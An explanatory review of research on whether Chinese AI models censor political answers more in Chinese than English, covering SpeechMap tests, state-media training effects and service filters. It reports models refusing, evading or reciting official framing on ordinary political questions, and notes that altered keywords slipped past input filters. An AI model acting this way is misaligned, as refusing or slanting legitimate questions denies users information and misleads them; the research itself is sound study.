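# Whether Chinese AI models censor political answers more in Chinese than in English

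## How the comparison is made and what the SpeechMap tests found

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, publish some of the most widely used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Chinese rules require these companies to keep certain political content out of their services. Since 2023, journalists and researchers have tested the models on subjects such as Taiwan, the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and China's leader, Xi Jinping, and have often found that the answer depended on the language of the question. A model that writes a full essay in English may refuse the same request in Chinese or reply with a government statement.

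Chinese models commonly censor political answers more in Chinese than in English, but the size of the difference varies widely. When asked about China, one 2025 DeepSeek model gave almost no real answers in Chinese but was fairly open in English. In other models the difference is modest, disappears on some topics, and is occasionally reversed. Some American models also show a difference. The tests below used models from 2024 and 2025 that all have successors now, though research published in 2026 still finds that prompt language affects the answers.

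Researchers disagree about the cause. *State media control influences large language models* reports that Chinese state media appears in the text that models learn from, and gives evidence that it influences their answers. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the humans, not the data*, attribute geopolitical bias to a later stage of training, which shapes how a model answers, and find that the prompt's language amplifies the bias.

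Researchers compare answers in two ways. The language gap is the difference between one model's answers to the same questions in Chinese and in English. The origin gap is the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models' answers to the same questions in the same language. A model can censor heavily and have no language gap if it refuses in both languages. The German broadcaster DW tested DeepSeek's chatbot and found a language gap on one question but none on another. Asked about the Communist Party's ban on the artist Ai Weiwei, the chatbot gave a detailed answer of about 700 words in English but refused to answer in Chinese. Asked about Xi and the end of presidential term limits, it only suggested talking about something else in both languages.

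### Where censorship enters and what it looks like

Censorship can affect a model's answers at three points. The earliest is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, mostly from the internet. If censors have removed mentions of an event from Chinese websites, the model has little Chinese text about it to learn from, even if the company never decided to censor it.

In the next stage, post-training, developers write sample answers for the model to copy, or rank several of its answers so that it learns which kind to prefer. Every developer does this, mainly to make a model useful and polite, but it can also teach the model to refuse a question about Tiananmen or give a stock answer about Tibet. Whatever a model learns in either stage of training is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so every copy of the model includes it.

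A service filter sits outside the model, in the app or the hosted service. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that users of DeepSeek's app in early 2025 saw the model write out its reasoning on a sensitive question, stop, delete its text and reply that it could not answer. DeepSeek lets anyone download its weights, and people who ran the model on their own computers avoided much of this censorship. Some refusals and biases remained, so the American company Perplexity published a retrained version, R1 1776. Results from the app can therefore differ from results from the downloaded weights, and DW's experience with the chatbot cannot show how much of the censorship came from the model itself.

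Censorship can take the form of a refusal, an evasive answer, or official framing, in which the answer adopts the Chinese government's terms or position but may still contain plenty of information. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) divides such behaviour into hard and soft censorship. Hard censorship covers open refusals, error messages and replies that are entirely off the subject. Soft censorship is the omission of something important from an answer that otherwise looks normal, such as a description of Stalin that leaves out the accusations of genocide. Official framing is usually soft censorship. Under this definition, an evasive answer is hard censorship if it consists only of a slogan and soft censorship if it partly answers the question. "Censorship" does not imply intent here, because outsiders can rarely establish why a model left something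 out.

The wording of a refusal gives some evidence of its source. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages, and denials that recur word for word after different questions, to filters around the model. They attribute refusals that the model phrases differently each time to post-training. These assumptions are reasonable but imperfect, because some of the differently phrased refusals came from models that did not recognise the politician.

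Counting only refusals can be very misleading. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models to describe 2,371 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported, and only 3.3% of about 156,000 responses were refusals. Baidu's model Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures, but it had one of the higher rates of omission. The omission measure is not very reliable for China, however. It counts a detail as omitted if a model leaves it out and at least 80% of the models mention it. Most of those models are Western, and in English they reached that level of agreement about the crimes of only 9 of the 57 figures born in China. Refusals were also rare when researchers at the University of Southern California tested DeepSeek's R1. Siyi Zhou, one of the researchers, told ChinaFile that R1 refused outright on fewer than 2% of more than 600 sensitive questions, while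 evasion and propaganda-like language were much more common.

The size of the language gap also depends on what is measured. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, counted how often chatbots repeated false claims that favour China, and found rates of 33% in Mandarin and 24% in English. That nine-point gap is small compared with the one the SpeechMap tests found.

### The same request in two languages

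Testers usually measure a language gap with paired prompts. They write a request, translate it, give both versions to the same model and compare the responses. Since the model and the content stay the same, any consistent difference should come from the language, provided the translation is equivalent.

A developer who uses the name xlr8harder ran a test of this kind in March 2025, giving each model 50 requests for criticism of the Chinese government, once in English and once in Chinese. TechCrunch reported the results on 20 March. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct complied with most of them in English and with only about half in Chinese. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, also complied less often in Chinese.

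The Claude result matters more than its size suggests, because Anthropic does not build its models under Chinese rules. Claude's greater reluctance in Chinese probably did not come from an instruction from Beijing, and whatever caused it could also account for part of the gap in Qwen. The pattern was not limited to the 50 requests. Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4o also refused more often in Chinese than in other languages when Noels and colleagues gave them a much milder task, essentially "tell me about this person". The Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic in that task.

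SpeechMap began as a small multilingual test of how models handle criticism of governments and grew into a broad survey of contentious requests, according to AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All*. Volunteers run the project on donations, and they publish all its data and code so others can reanalyze the results.

### English, Chinese and Finnish

On 1 May 2025 SpeechMap published a larger comparison of Chinese models. It used a fixed set of 50 questions sensitive in China and added Finnish as a control. An AI judge classed each response as "complete" if it gave enough information to answer the question, "evasive" if it avoided a real answer, or "denial" if it refused. Much of the "evasive" class was very crude official framing rather than simple avoidance.

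Most of what is known about this round comes from Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, a group in the United States that studies Chinese media. Colville's *China Chatbot 20* compared DeepSeek's R1 with Alibaba's Qwen3, then just released, and found that R1 refused and evaded more in all three languages. Even in English, the more permissive language, Qwen3 gave complete answers to only about 60% of the questions, or some 30 of the 50. In English it refused anything that mocked Xi or mentioned Tiananmen. On Hong Kong or Chinese democracy it produced essays that explained the merits of government policy. The form of the request also affected the response. Qwen3 fully answered a request for a speech condemning the loss of Tibetan cultural autonomy, since a speech is openly one person's opinion.

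In June 2025 Colville returned to the data for the China Media Project, after DeepSeek had released R1-0528, an update of R1. DeepSeek developed both models from the earlier V3. Of the 50 questions asked in Chinese, V3 (December 2024) gave complete answers to 26 (52%), R1 (January 2025) to 15 (30%), and R1-0528 (May 2025) to one (2%). That one answer was a satirical piece on China's social credit system. In *_China_Chatbot_22*, Colville does not regard that topic as especially sensitive and would put R1-0528's score at zero.

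R1-0528 was more restrictive than the original R1 in Chinese but slightly more open in English, so the gap between the languages widened from both ends. The gap also extended beyond Chinese politics. When Colville asked R1-0528 about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, it gave a detailed reply in English, but in Chinese it answered that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. Questions about Boris Johnson's time in office and India's record on free expression produced the same split. Since there is no obvious reason to write a rule protecting Johnson, it seems more likely that the model has a general habit of answering political questions in Chinese like a foreign ministry spokesman than that it follows a list of banned topics.

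Some positions were the same in every language. When Colville asked in English about Arunachal Pradesh, a state that India administers and China claims, both versions of R1 replied that it "has been an integral part of China since ancient times." English is also not always the freer choice, as the answers to one question show. In Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba’s AI Bias Problem*, the China Media Project describes asking Qwen whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages opinion, while the English one kept closer to the leadership's priorities.

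A test with only Chinese and English cannot show whether a model is unusually closed in Chinese or unusually open in English. Colville reports that with R1-0528, open answers also fell sharply in Finnish but held up in English. If Chinese were the special case, the Finnish answers should have resembled the English ones, so for this model at least, English looks like the exception. Noels and colleagues found high refusal rates in Arabic for DeepSeek and Qwen, which would fit that reading, although they tested older models on a different task.

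Colville also concludes that post-training caused the decline in open answers from V3 to R1-0528. All these DeepSeek models share the same pre-training, and a related model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without human examples or rankings, answered every sensitive question openly. The inference is sound, but it explains only why DeepSeek's models became less open over five months, not why the decline did not affect English.

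### How far to trust the figures

The test has only 50 questions, so its results are imprecise. If one treats the questions as a random sample of all the sensitive questions a person might ask, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of complete answers and n is the number of questions. With p at 0.5 and n at 50, the margin is 0.139, or about 14 percentage points either way. V3's true rate could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 66%, given its score of 52%, and a ten-point gap between languages in a single model would be weak evidence of a real difference.

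The fall from V3 to R1 is 22 points. For two separate samples of 50, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 40. But both models answered the same questions, so a better test looks only at the questions on which their results differ. R1 gave 11 fewer complete answers than V3. If it lost 11 and gained none, chance would produce such a result about one time in 1,000; if it lost 20 and gained nine, about one time in 16. The totals don't show which happened. Chance would produce the drop from R1 to R1-0528, from 15 complete answers to one, less than one time in 1,000, whichever individual answers changed.

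Translation is a bigger worry than chance. In the March test, Claude translated the requests into Chinese, and xlr8harder did not check the translations. A clumsy or needlessly blunt translation might provoke refusals that a native speaker's wording would not. Geoffrey Rockwell, a professor of digital humanities at the University of Alberta, told TechCrunch that people in China may have their own, less direct ways of criticising the government, which a literal translation of an English request for criticism would miss. A model might handle indirect Chinese questions better than these tests suggest, or worse if its training covered indirect criticism too. Poor translation could inflate the gap in any one model, but it cannot explain the decline across DeepSeek's versions, because they were all tested on the same questions.

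SpeechMap first used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade responses and later replaced it with Grok-4.1-fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Before the change, SpeechMap tested candidate replacements on several hundred responses, and most agreed with GPT-4o on slightly less than 80% of them. "Evasive" was the hardest label to apply. When Grok regraded 569,000 responses from the project's wider survey, about 5% of the labels changed, nearly all of them to or from "evasive". The changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall share of complete answers barely shifted, but the shares for individual models moved by as much as ten points.

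R1-0528's Chinese answers were overwhelmingly evasive, and evasive answers are the ones judges classify least reliably. A judge that was stricter with Chinese prose than with English would create a language gap by itself, and SpeechMap's agreement figures cannot rule this out because they are not broken down by language. Correcting for a ten-point error would still leave R1-0528's performance in Chinese far below its performance in English, but an error of that size could easily account for the whole gap in a milder model.

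The judge can also be too lenient. Colville reviewed responses that it had passed as successful criticism of China and found that some avoided the point. One request was for a satirical essay on the number of surveillance cameras in the country, and the response mocked many things about Chinese society without mentioning the loss of privacy to the state. Another was for a list of environmental disasters caused by economic growth, a subject Xi himself has promoted. Requests like these raise a model's score in any language but reveal little about what it will write when the subject is dangerous.

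## The view that Chinese-language training text explains the gap

One explanation for the language gap is that models learn about politics in Chinese largely from a web that the government censors and fills with its own material. Vagrant Gautam, a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, briefly makes this argument in BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*, a reprint of TechCrunch's article on the March 2025 test. Gautam said that models are statistical machines, so a model trained on little Chinese text that criticises the government is less likely to write such text. Far more of this criticism exists in English, so the same model produces it more readily in English.

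Chinese-language text contains less criticism of the government because of censorship, and more praise because of state media. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and five colleagues develop the argument about state media in *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature in May 2026. They point out that state outlets are often free to read, while independent publishers are making their articles harder to get, and some, such as the New York Times, are suing AI companies for using them. A program that collects free text from the web will therefore pick up a lot of state media. A model answering in Chinese draws more heavily on the Chinese part of its training data, so its answers are more favourable to the government. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the same researchers write that they have no evidence that any government was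 trying to influence the models.

If Chinese-language training text explains the gap, the gap should appear wherever a model's developer is based, since American companies also train on Chinese web pages. Most of the evidence for this view comes from American models.

### Evidence from popular chatbots

In June 2025 the American Security Project, a US think tank, applied the argument to four American chatbots (OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok) and to DeepSeek's R1. Its brief, *Evidence of CCP Censorship, Propaganda in U.S. LLM Responses* (2025), attributes the chatbots' pro-Beijing answers to Chinese censorship and disinformation in the world's AI training data.

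The AI Incident Database's *Major AI chatbots parrot CCP propaganda* (2025) compares answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Copilot and DeepSeek to the same questions in English and Simplified Chinese. When asked in English about the origin of Covid-19, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok described transmission from an animal at a market in Wuhan and mentioned a possible laboratory leak. In Chinese, all five chatbots called the origin an unsolved mystery or a natural spillover, and Gemini added that tests had found the virus in the United States and France before Wuhan. When asked in English what happened on 4 June 1989, every chatbot except DeepSeek replied with "The Tiananmen Square Massacre". In Chinese, only ChatGPT used the word "massacre", while Copilot and DeepSeek called it "The June 4th Incident".

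Some of these examples are weak evidence, because a model could have learned the same answers from uncensored text. Most scientists also favour natural spillover. "June 4th Incident" suits the government, but it is the everyday Chinese name for the event, and the Party's critics use it too. The main weakness is that the brief does not test its judgement about the cause with an experiment. It also suggests another cause for Copilot, the American chatbot that came out worst: Microsoft runs five data centres in mainland China and has to follow Chinese content rules there.

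NewsGuard's audit of July 2026, which found chatbots repeating pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin, was more systematic. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) lists the 11 chatbots: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Grok, Claude, Meta AI, Perplexity, You.com's Smart Assistant, Inflection's Pi, Mistral's Vibe and DeepSeek, the only Chinese one. For those figures, testers raised each of ten false claims twice, once in a neutral question and once in the voice of a user who already believed it, so each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language. DeepSeek repeated the claims in six answers in English (30%) and ten in Mandarin (50%), while ChatGPT, Gemini and Pi did slightly worse in English. The results for individual chatbots are weak evidence because the samples are so small, and the combined figures, though stronger,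 still rest on only ten claims.

Lin and Blachez blame the sources available in each language, and some of the evidence is visible because many of the chatbots cite web pages. Asked in Mandarin whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach President Lai Ching-te, Mistral's chatbot said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency. In English, it said there was no credible evidence of such a petition. Chinese pages from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, appeared nine times in the Mandarin answers, while no Sputnik pages appeared in the English ones.

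A chatbot that finds a Xinhua article while answering may not have learned anything from Xinhua in training. The audit is therefore good evidence that Chinese-language sources slant the answers, but it cannot separate the effect of training from that of live search. Stock propaganda phrases such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China" may be a better sign of training's influence, since models can write them without looking anything up. They appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

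### From state media to a model's answers

Waight and colleagues tried to follow the influence step by step, starting with CulturaX, an open training dataset of text in 167 languages taken from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with two sets of what they call state-coordinated media. The larger set contains about 530,000 newspaper articles that an earlier study had traced to scripts from the central government. The other contains about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

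To find copied passages, Waight and colleagues broke each document into overlapping runs of five words and compared documents by cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), where a and b list how often each run occurs in the two documents. The score is 0 if the documents share no run and 1 if they use the same runs in the same proportions. They counted a score of 0.2 or higher as a match. Two research assistants checked pairs scoring only 0.2 to 0.3, and even there one judged that 86% involved copying and the other 95%.

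About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese total. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a company that blocked those sites would still miss most of the copied text. In Good Authority, the researchers say state content is 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia. That figure is somewhat high because it compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copies of Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was 12 to 1.

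AI companies could have filtered state-coordinated media out of their training data, which outsiders cannot inspect. Waight and colleagues therefore gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of 1,000 phrases typical of such media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web pages. Messing, a co-author, reports much higher rates for newer models, but some of the rise may be due to a change in method. According to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and were allowed longer answers.

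Completing a phrase from memory shows that the phrase was in a model's training data, but not that it changed how the model answers political questions. To test that, the researchers gave additional pre-training to Llama 2 13b, a small model from the American company Meta that had been trained on very little Chinese. One version received government-scripted news, another received unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics, and a third received general Chinese web text from CulturaX. All versions then had the same English-language training in following instructions. The researchers asked each version 144 questions about China, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the base model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had made no difference, GPT-4o would have picked each version's answer over the base model's about half the time.

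After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer to Chinese questions almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, it answered "Is China an autocracy?" with the claim that China is a democratic country. The base model and the version trained on general web text both answered that China is autocratic. The effect was strongest in Chinese, but it spread to languages that share written characters with Chinese, such as Japanese, and to some extent to English.

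This is the only part of the study that directly tests cause and effect. It shows that state media can tilt a model's answers, and more so in Chinese than in English, but the effect is probably smaller in commercial models. Llama 2's Chinese was so limited that the added articles must have supplied much of what it learned about politics in that language. The text a model is trained on last also has extra influence, as the researchers acknowledge, and here that was always the added text. The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much.

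All three kinds of text made the model more favourable to the government, including the general web pages, from which the researchers had removed documents matching state media. Some of this effect may therefore come from censorship of ordinary websites, or from Chinese writers who think well of their country. Scripted news had the largest effect, larger than unscripted state-controlled news on the same topics, so the state's own wording seems to matter too.

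### The gap in commercial models

The next test was whether the same pattern appears in models that people use. Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine research assistants choose the more favourable answer in each pair without knowing which language the prompt had been in. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time. On other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

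When AI models judged the answers instead of people, they rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company had the wider gap. The result also held for questions about Xi or the Communist Party that real users had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

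Several models gave more favorable answers in Chinese than in English about Russia and North Korea, whose governments Beijing treats as friends. Chinese prompts brought no clear advantage for Britain or the United States. One would expect this pattern from Chinese state media. It counts against the idea that models are more polite about governments in general when they write in Chinese.

Patriotism is harder to rule out, since Chinese people writing freely might still praise their government more than foreigners do. To test this, the last of the six studies covers 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. If patriotism were the cause, models should favour a country in its own language whether or not its press is free. Instead, they did so mainly where the press is least free, and in the freest countries the effect was absent or slightly reversed. Messing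 puts the correlation with press freedom at -0.89 for newer models, so press freedom accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries (0.89²). Countries with a controlled press differ from others in many ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that press control is the cause, but the pattern is hard to explain by Chinese rules or by American companies training their models to please governments such as Turkmenistan's.

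By the time Nature published the study, the models it tested were out of date, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones. *Model Audit*, a page on the project's website, covers GPT-5.4 and 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. After two years of development, every model was still more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

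### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

Any comparison between Chinese and English depends on how the prompts are translated. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoids most of this problem by comparing the two written forms of Chinese. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China, and Traditional characters are standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where the internet is freer. A prompt can be switched from one to the other without changing its words or grammar. If censored training text causes the gap, answers in Simplified Chinese should be closer to the official line than answers in Traditional Chinese.

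In one example, ChatGPT received a request in Simplified Chinese about the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. It wrote a paragraph on their language, festivals and dances, with a vague mention of "tense relations" with the Han majority. Its reply to the same request in Traditional Chinese described surveillance, camps and genocide.

The full results varied by model. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Ahmed and colleagues asked seven American models about more than 1,100 sensitive subjects, ten times each, and used 491 ordinary nouns for comparison. They then ran the answers through a program trained to distinguish Baidu's censored online encyclopedia from Chinese Wikipedia. When tested on news articles, the program distinguished Chinese state media from the New York Times with 91% accuracy. For GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2, it labelled significantly more of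 the Simplified answers than of the Traditional ones as resembling censored text. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Sonnet, it labelled almost none of the Simplified answers this way but a substantial share of the Traditional ones. Llama also showed a difference on the ordinary nouns, which censorship cannot easily explain.

Refusals mostly ran against the theory. The seven models refused 9,835 times in Traditional Chinese and 7,850 times in Simplified, and five of the seven refused more often in Traditional, though Gemini 1.5 Flash accounts for most of the difference. Ahmed and colleagues treat a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias, but censored training text should not produce more refusals in Traditional Chinese, where text is less censored. Their evidence on tone fits the theory better. Six of the seven models gave more opinionated answers in Traditional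 Chinese, and the difference was statistically significant for four, although two of those four also differed significantly on the ordinary nouns.

The Llama experiment suggests one reason for these mixed results. Training on Simplified Chinese articles also affected answers in Traditional Chinese, more than in any other language Waight and colleagues tested for spillover. If state media in one script influences answers in both, comparing the scripts will understate its effect.

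### How much the argument explains

Waight and colleagues say that none of their six studies is decisive and that each result could have another explanation, but they argue that state control of the media explains all six together better than any rival explanation does. This argument is persuasive for American models because state text is in the training data, the models can recite it, adding more of it changes a small model's answers, and the gap appears in many languages whose governments have no power over the developers. The size of the effect in a commercial model is still unknown because nobody outside the companies can train one without the state media and compare the results.

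The argument is less complete for Chinese models. The language comparisons in the Nature paper cover only OpenAI and Anthropic models, and Ahmed and colleagues left Chinese models out because deliberate controls would have confused the results. The newer tests include DeepSeek, but V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one in only 59% of comparisons. That gap is small compared with the other tests because the English answers were already strongly favourable to China, describing its political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", a Communist Party slogan.

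*Cross-Model Audit*, a third page on the website, therefore also measures the origin gap. It ranks nine models in both languages with the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a strength s, so that model i beats model j with probability sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ). V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages, with about 40 times the odds of the average model, which would mean winning about 98% of comparisons with an average opponent. A developer in China may well use more Chinese text, and that text would have some influence on English answers, but the influence would have to be very large to produce English answers like these.

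Training text is also a poor explanation for refusals. State newspapers could teach a model to praise the Party, but they contain few examples of anyone declining to answer a question. The website's audits provide little evidence about the behaviour that SpeechMap found, because they leave out every question that a model refused in either language, which removed 22.5% of the questions for V4 Pro. A second NewsGuard audit, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, against 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer.

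## The view that developers' controls under Chinese rules explain the gap

Chinese law requires AI providers to restrict political content. On this view, companies train or filter their models to comply, and do so most strictly in Chinese, the language of their users at home and presumably of the officials who check their work. This would explain why models refuse to answer, which they could hardly learn from state newspapers. There is strong evidence that Chinese companies control their models, but weaker evidence that they apply the controls more strictly in Chinese, partly because they do not publish their keyword lists or the examples they use to train models to refuse.

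### What the rules require

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 17 covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Before releasing one, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Pan and Xu (2026) report in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that 238 services completed the filing in 2024.

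Technical standards turn these general duties into a test, described in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) by CEIAS, a think tank in Slovakia. The provider submits 2,000 questions, and the model must handle at least 90% of them acceptably, either by refusing or by answering within approved limits. It may wrongly refuse no more than 5% of the harmless ones. A model can pass by reciting the official position, as many Chinese models do. CEIAS thinks the companies probably write the harmless questions themselves, so a model could pass and still refuse many innocent questions that touch on a sensitive subject. Providers must also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords.

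The regulator also checks models after release. Pan and Xu describe a campaign from April to July 2025 in which it made companies change their products. Some, such as 360, improved the software that blocks political and pornographic content. BaiChuan, a model developer, stopped using "questionable data sources" and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. BaiChuan's case shows why the two explanations can be hard to separate. If a company drops Chinese websites that criticize the government from its training data because of the rules, the effect on the model will look the same as that of a censored web.

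### Filters around the model

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (March 2025), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chat services in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, five times each. They decrypted the traffic between the browser and the companies' servers, which let them see text that users never saw.

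The services blocked questions at up to three points. An input filter checked the question before the model answered. Some services could also stop after searching the web. An output filter checked the answer as the model wrote it and, if it found forbidden content, cut the answer off and usually replaced it with an error message. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a complete answer naming Xi, but the screen showed only a content warning.

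Input filters behave much like the keyword filters on older Chinese platforms. Every question they blocked contained a word or combination of words that triggered the filter by itself, and altering those words got each question through. Output filters are less predictable because the model words its answer differently each time. In 349 cases, an output filter stopped a question at least once in five attempts, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them.

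The table gives the number of questions, out of 80, that each service blocked at least once.

| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 (74%) | 61 (76%) | 66 (83%) |
| Kimi | 37 (46%) | 39 (49%) | 41 (51%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 (35%) | 30 (38%) | 30 (38%) |
| Qwen | 16 (20%) | 24 (30%) | 22 (28%) |
| Doubao | 3 (4%) | 5 (6%) | 6 (8%) |

All five services blocked slightly more in Chinese, but only Qwen had a gap of as much as ten points between English and Simplified Chinese. The differences on individual questions were larger. The input filters of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English. Qwen's filter blocked two of the three questions about disputed territory in English, although the service usually answered those two in Chinese. Filters can therefore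 create a language gap in either direction on a single question, but the overall blocking rates of these filters were too similar across languages to produce a gap as large as the one SpeechMap found in R1-0528.

Downloaded weights come without these filters. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) ran a small version of R1 on a laptop. The model answered questions about Tiananmen and the repression of the Uyghurs and, unlike the online R1, described Xi. It would not discuss whether Xi had done anything bad, though it readily answered the same question about Donald Trump. The comparison is imperfect because the small versions were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's knowledge, so they differed from the online R1 in more than the lack of filters.

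Researchers often avoid the app by using an API, which lets programs send questions to a model, but this does not always avoid the filter. In tests for *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek's own API sometimes returned the error "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

Removing the filters does not remove all the censorship. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to get rid of the official line. In an older comparison by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Alibaba's and BaiChuan's models gave different answers on Chinese platforms than on Hugging Face, an American site that hosts models, while DeepSeek's favoured the Communist Party on both.

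### Pan and Xu's comparison of nine models

Pan and Xu, of Stanford and Princeton, made the most detailed case that government rules shape Chinese models. They wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawing on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. Most of the questions ask the model to describe a person, event, organisation or law.

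They tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They asked each model all 145 questions, in random order, in each of 100 conversations. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

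The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate imprisoned by China, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

Pan and Xu compared these results with answers to the same questions in English for every model except Ernie Bot. They report that all the models refused more in Chinese, but that the language gap was much smaller than the origin gap. "All" cannot be quite right, since GPT-3.5 refused nothing in Chinese and could not have refused less in English. They show the English rates only on a graph, and the supporting information gives exact rates only for Chinese, so readers have to calculate the size of each model's gap from the published data.

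They infer from this that training text cannot fully explain why Chinese models refuse more than American ones. The Chinese models refused far more than the American ones in both languages. If Chinese text caused the refusals, they should be common in Chinese and much rarer in English.

This is a reasonable explanation of the gap between Chinese and American models, but it does little to explain the gap between Chinese and English answers. Suppose a Chinese model refuses 40% of questions in Chinese and 30% in English, while an American model refuses none in either language. Developers' controls may well explain a refusal rate of 30% in both languages. The extra ten percentage points in Chinese could come from stricter controls in that language, from training text, or from something else, and the comparison with the American model cannot show which.

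Even for the origin gap, the argument assumes that Chinese text has little effect on English answers. Waight and colleagues found that some of the effect carries over to English, so the language gap understates the influence of training text. The American models are better evidence that controls explain the origin gap. They also learned from Chinese web pages but almost never refused, so Chinese text alone evidently does not make a model refuse a third of such political questions.

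Pan and Xu also found that the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects such as the 1911 Revolution or China's law on domestic violence. They conclude that weaker technology or different customers cannot explain the refusals, which seems right. The result is weaker evidence against the training-text explanation. Pan and Xu confirmed their choice of these subjects by checking that Baidu's censored search engine had information about them, so Chinese text about them is easier to find, and a gap caused by training text would also be smaller on these questions.

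The other evidence comes from ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. This fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but ChatGLM is a single model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain why it refused less. They say their study does not establish that regulation caused the censorship.

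Differences in wording may also have affected the language gap. Several of the questions in Pan and Xu's published list are blunter in English. One uses "June 4th Incident" in Chinese and "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. Another uses "three years of difficulty" in Chinese and "Great Chinese Famine" in English. If blunter wording provokes refusals, it would have raised the refusal rates in English and made the gap look smaller than it was. At least one question may have had the opposite effect, since it uses "Republic of China" in Chinese and only "Taiwan" in English.

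### What refusals and favourability can show

If a model never refuses, its refusal rate is the same in both languages even if its answers differ. GPT-4o refused essentially none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, but when Waight and colleagues tested it, its answers were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. Refusal rates are also hard to compare across studies. The University of Southern California researchers found that R1 refused fewer than 2% of their sensitive questions, while Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused 36% of a different set.

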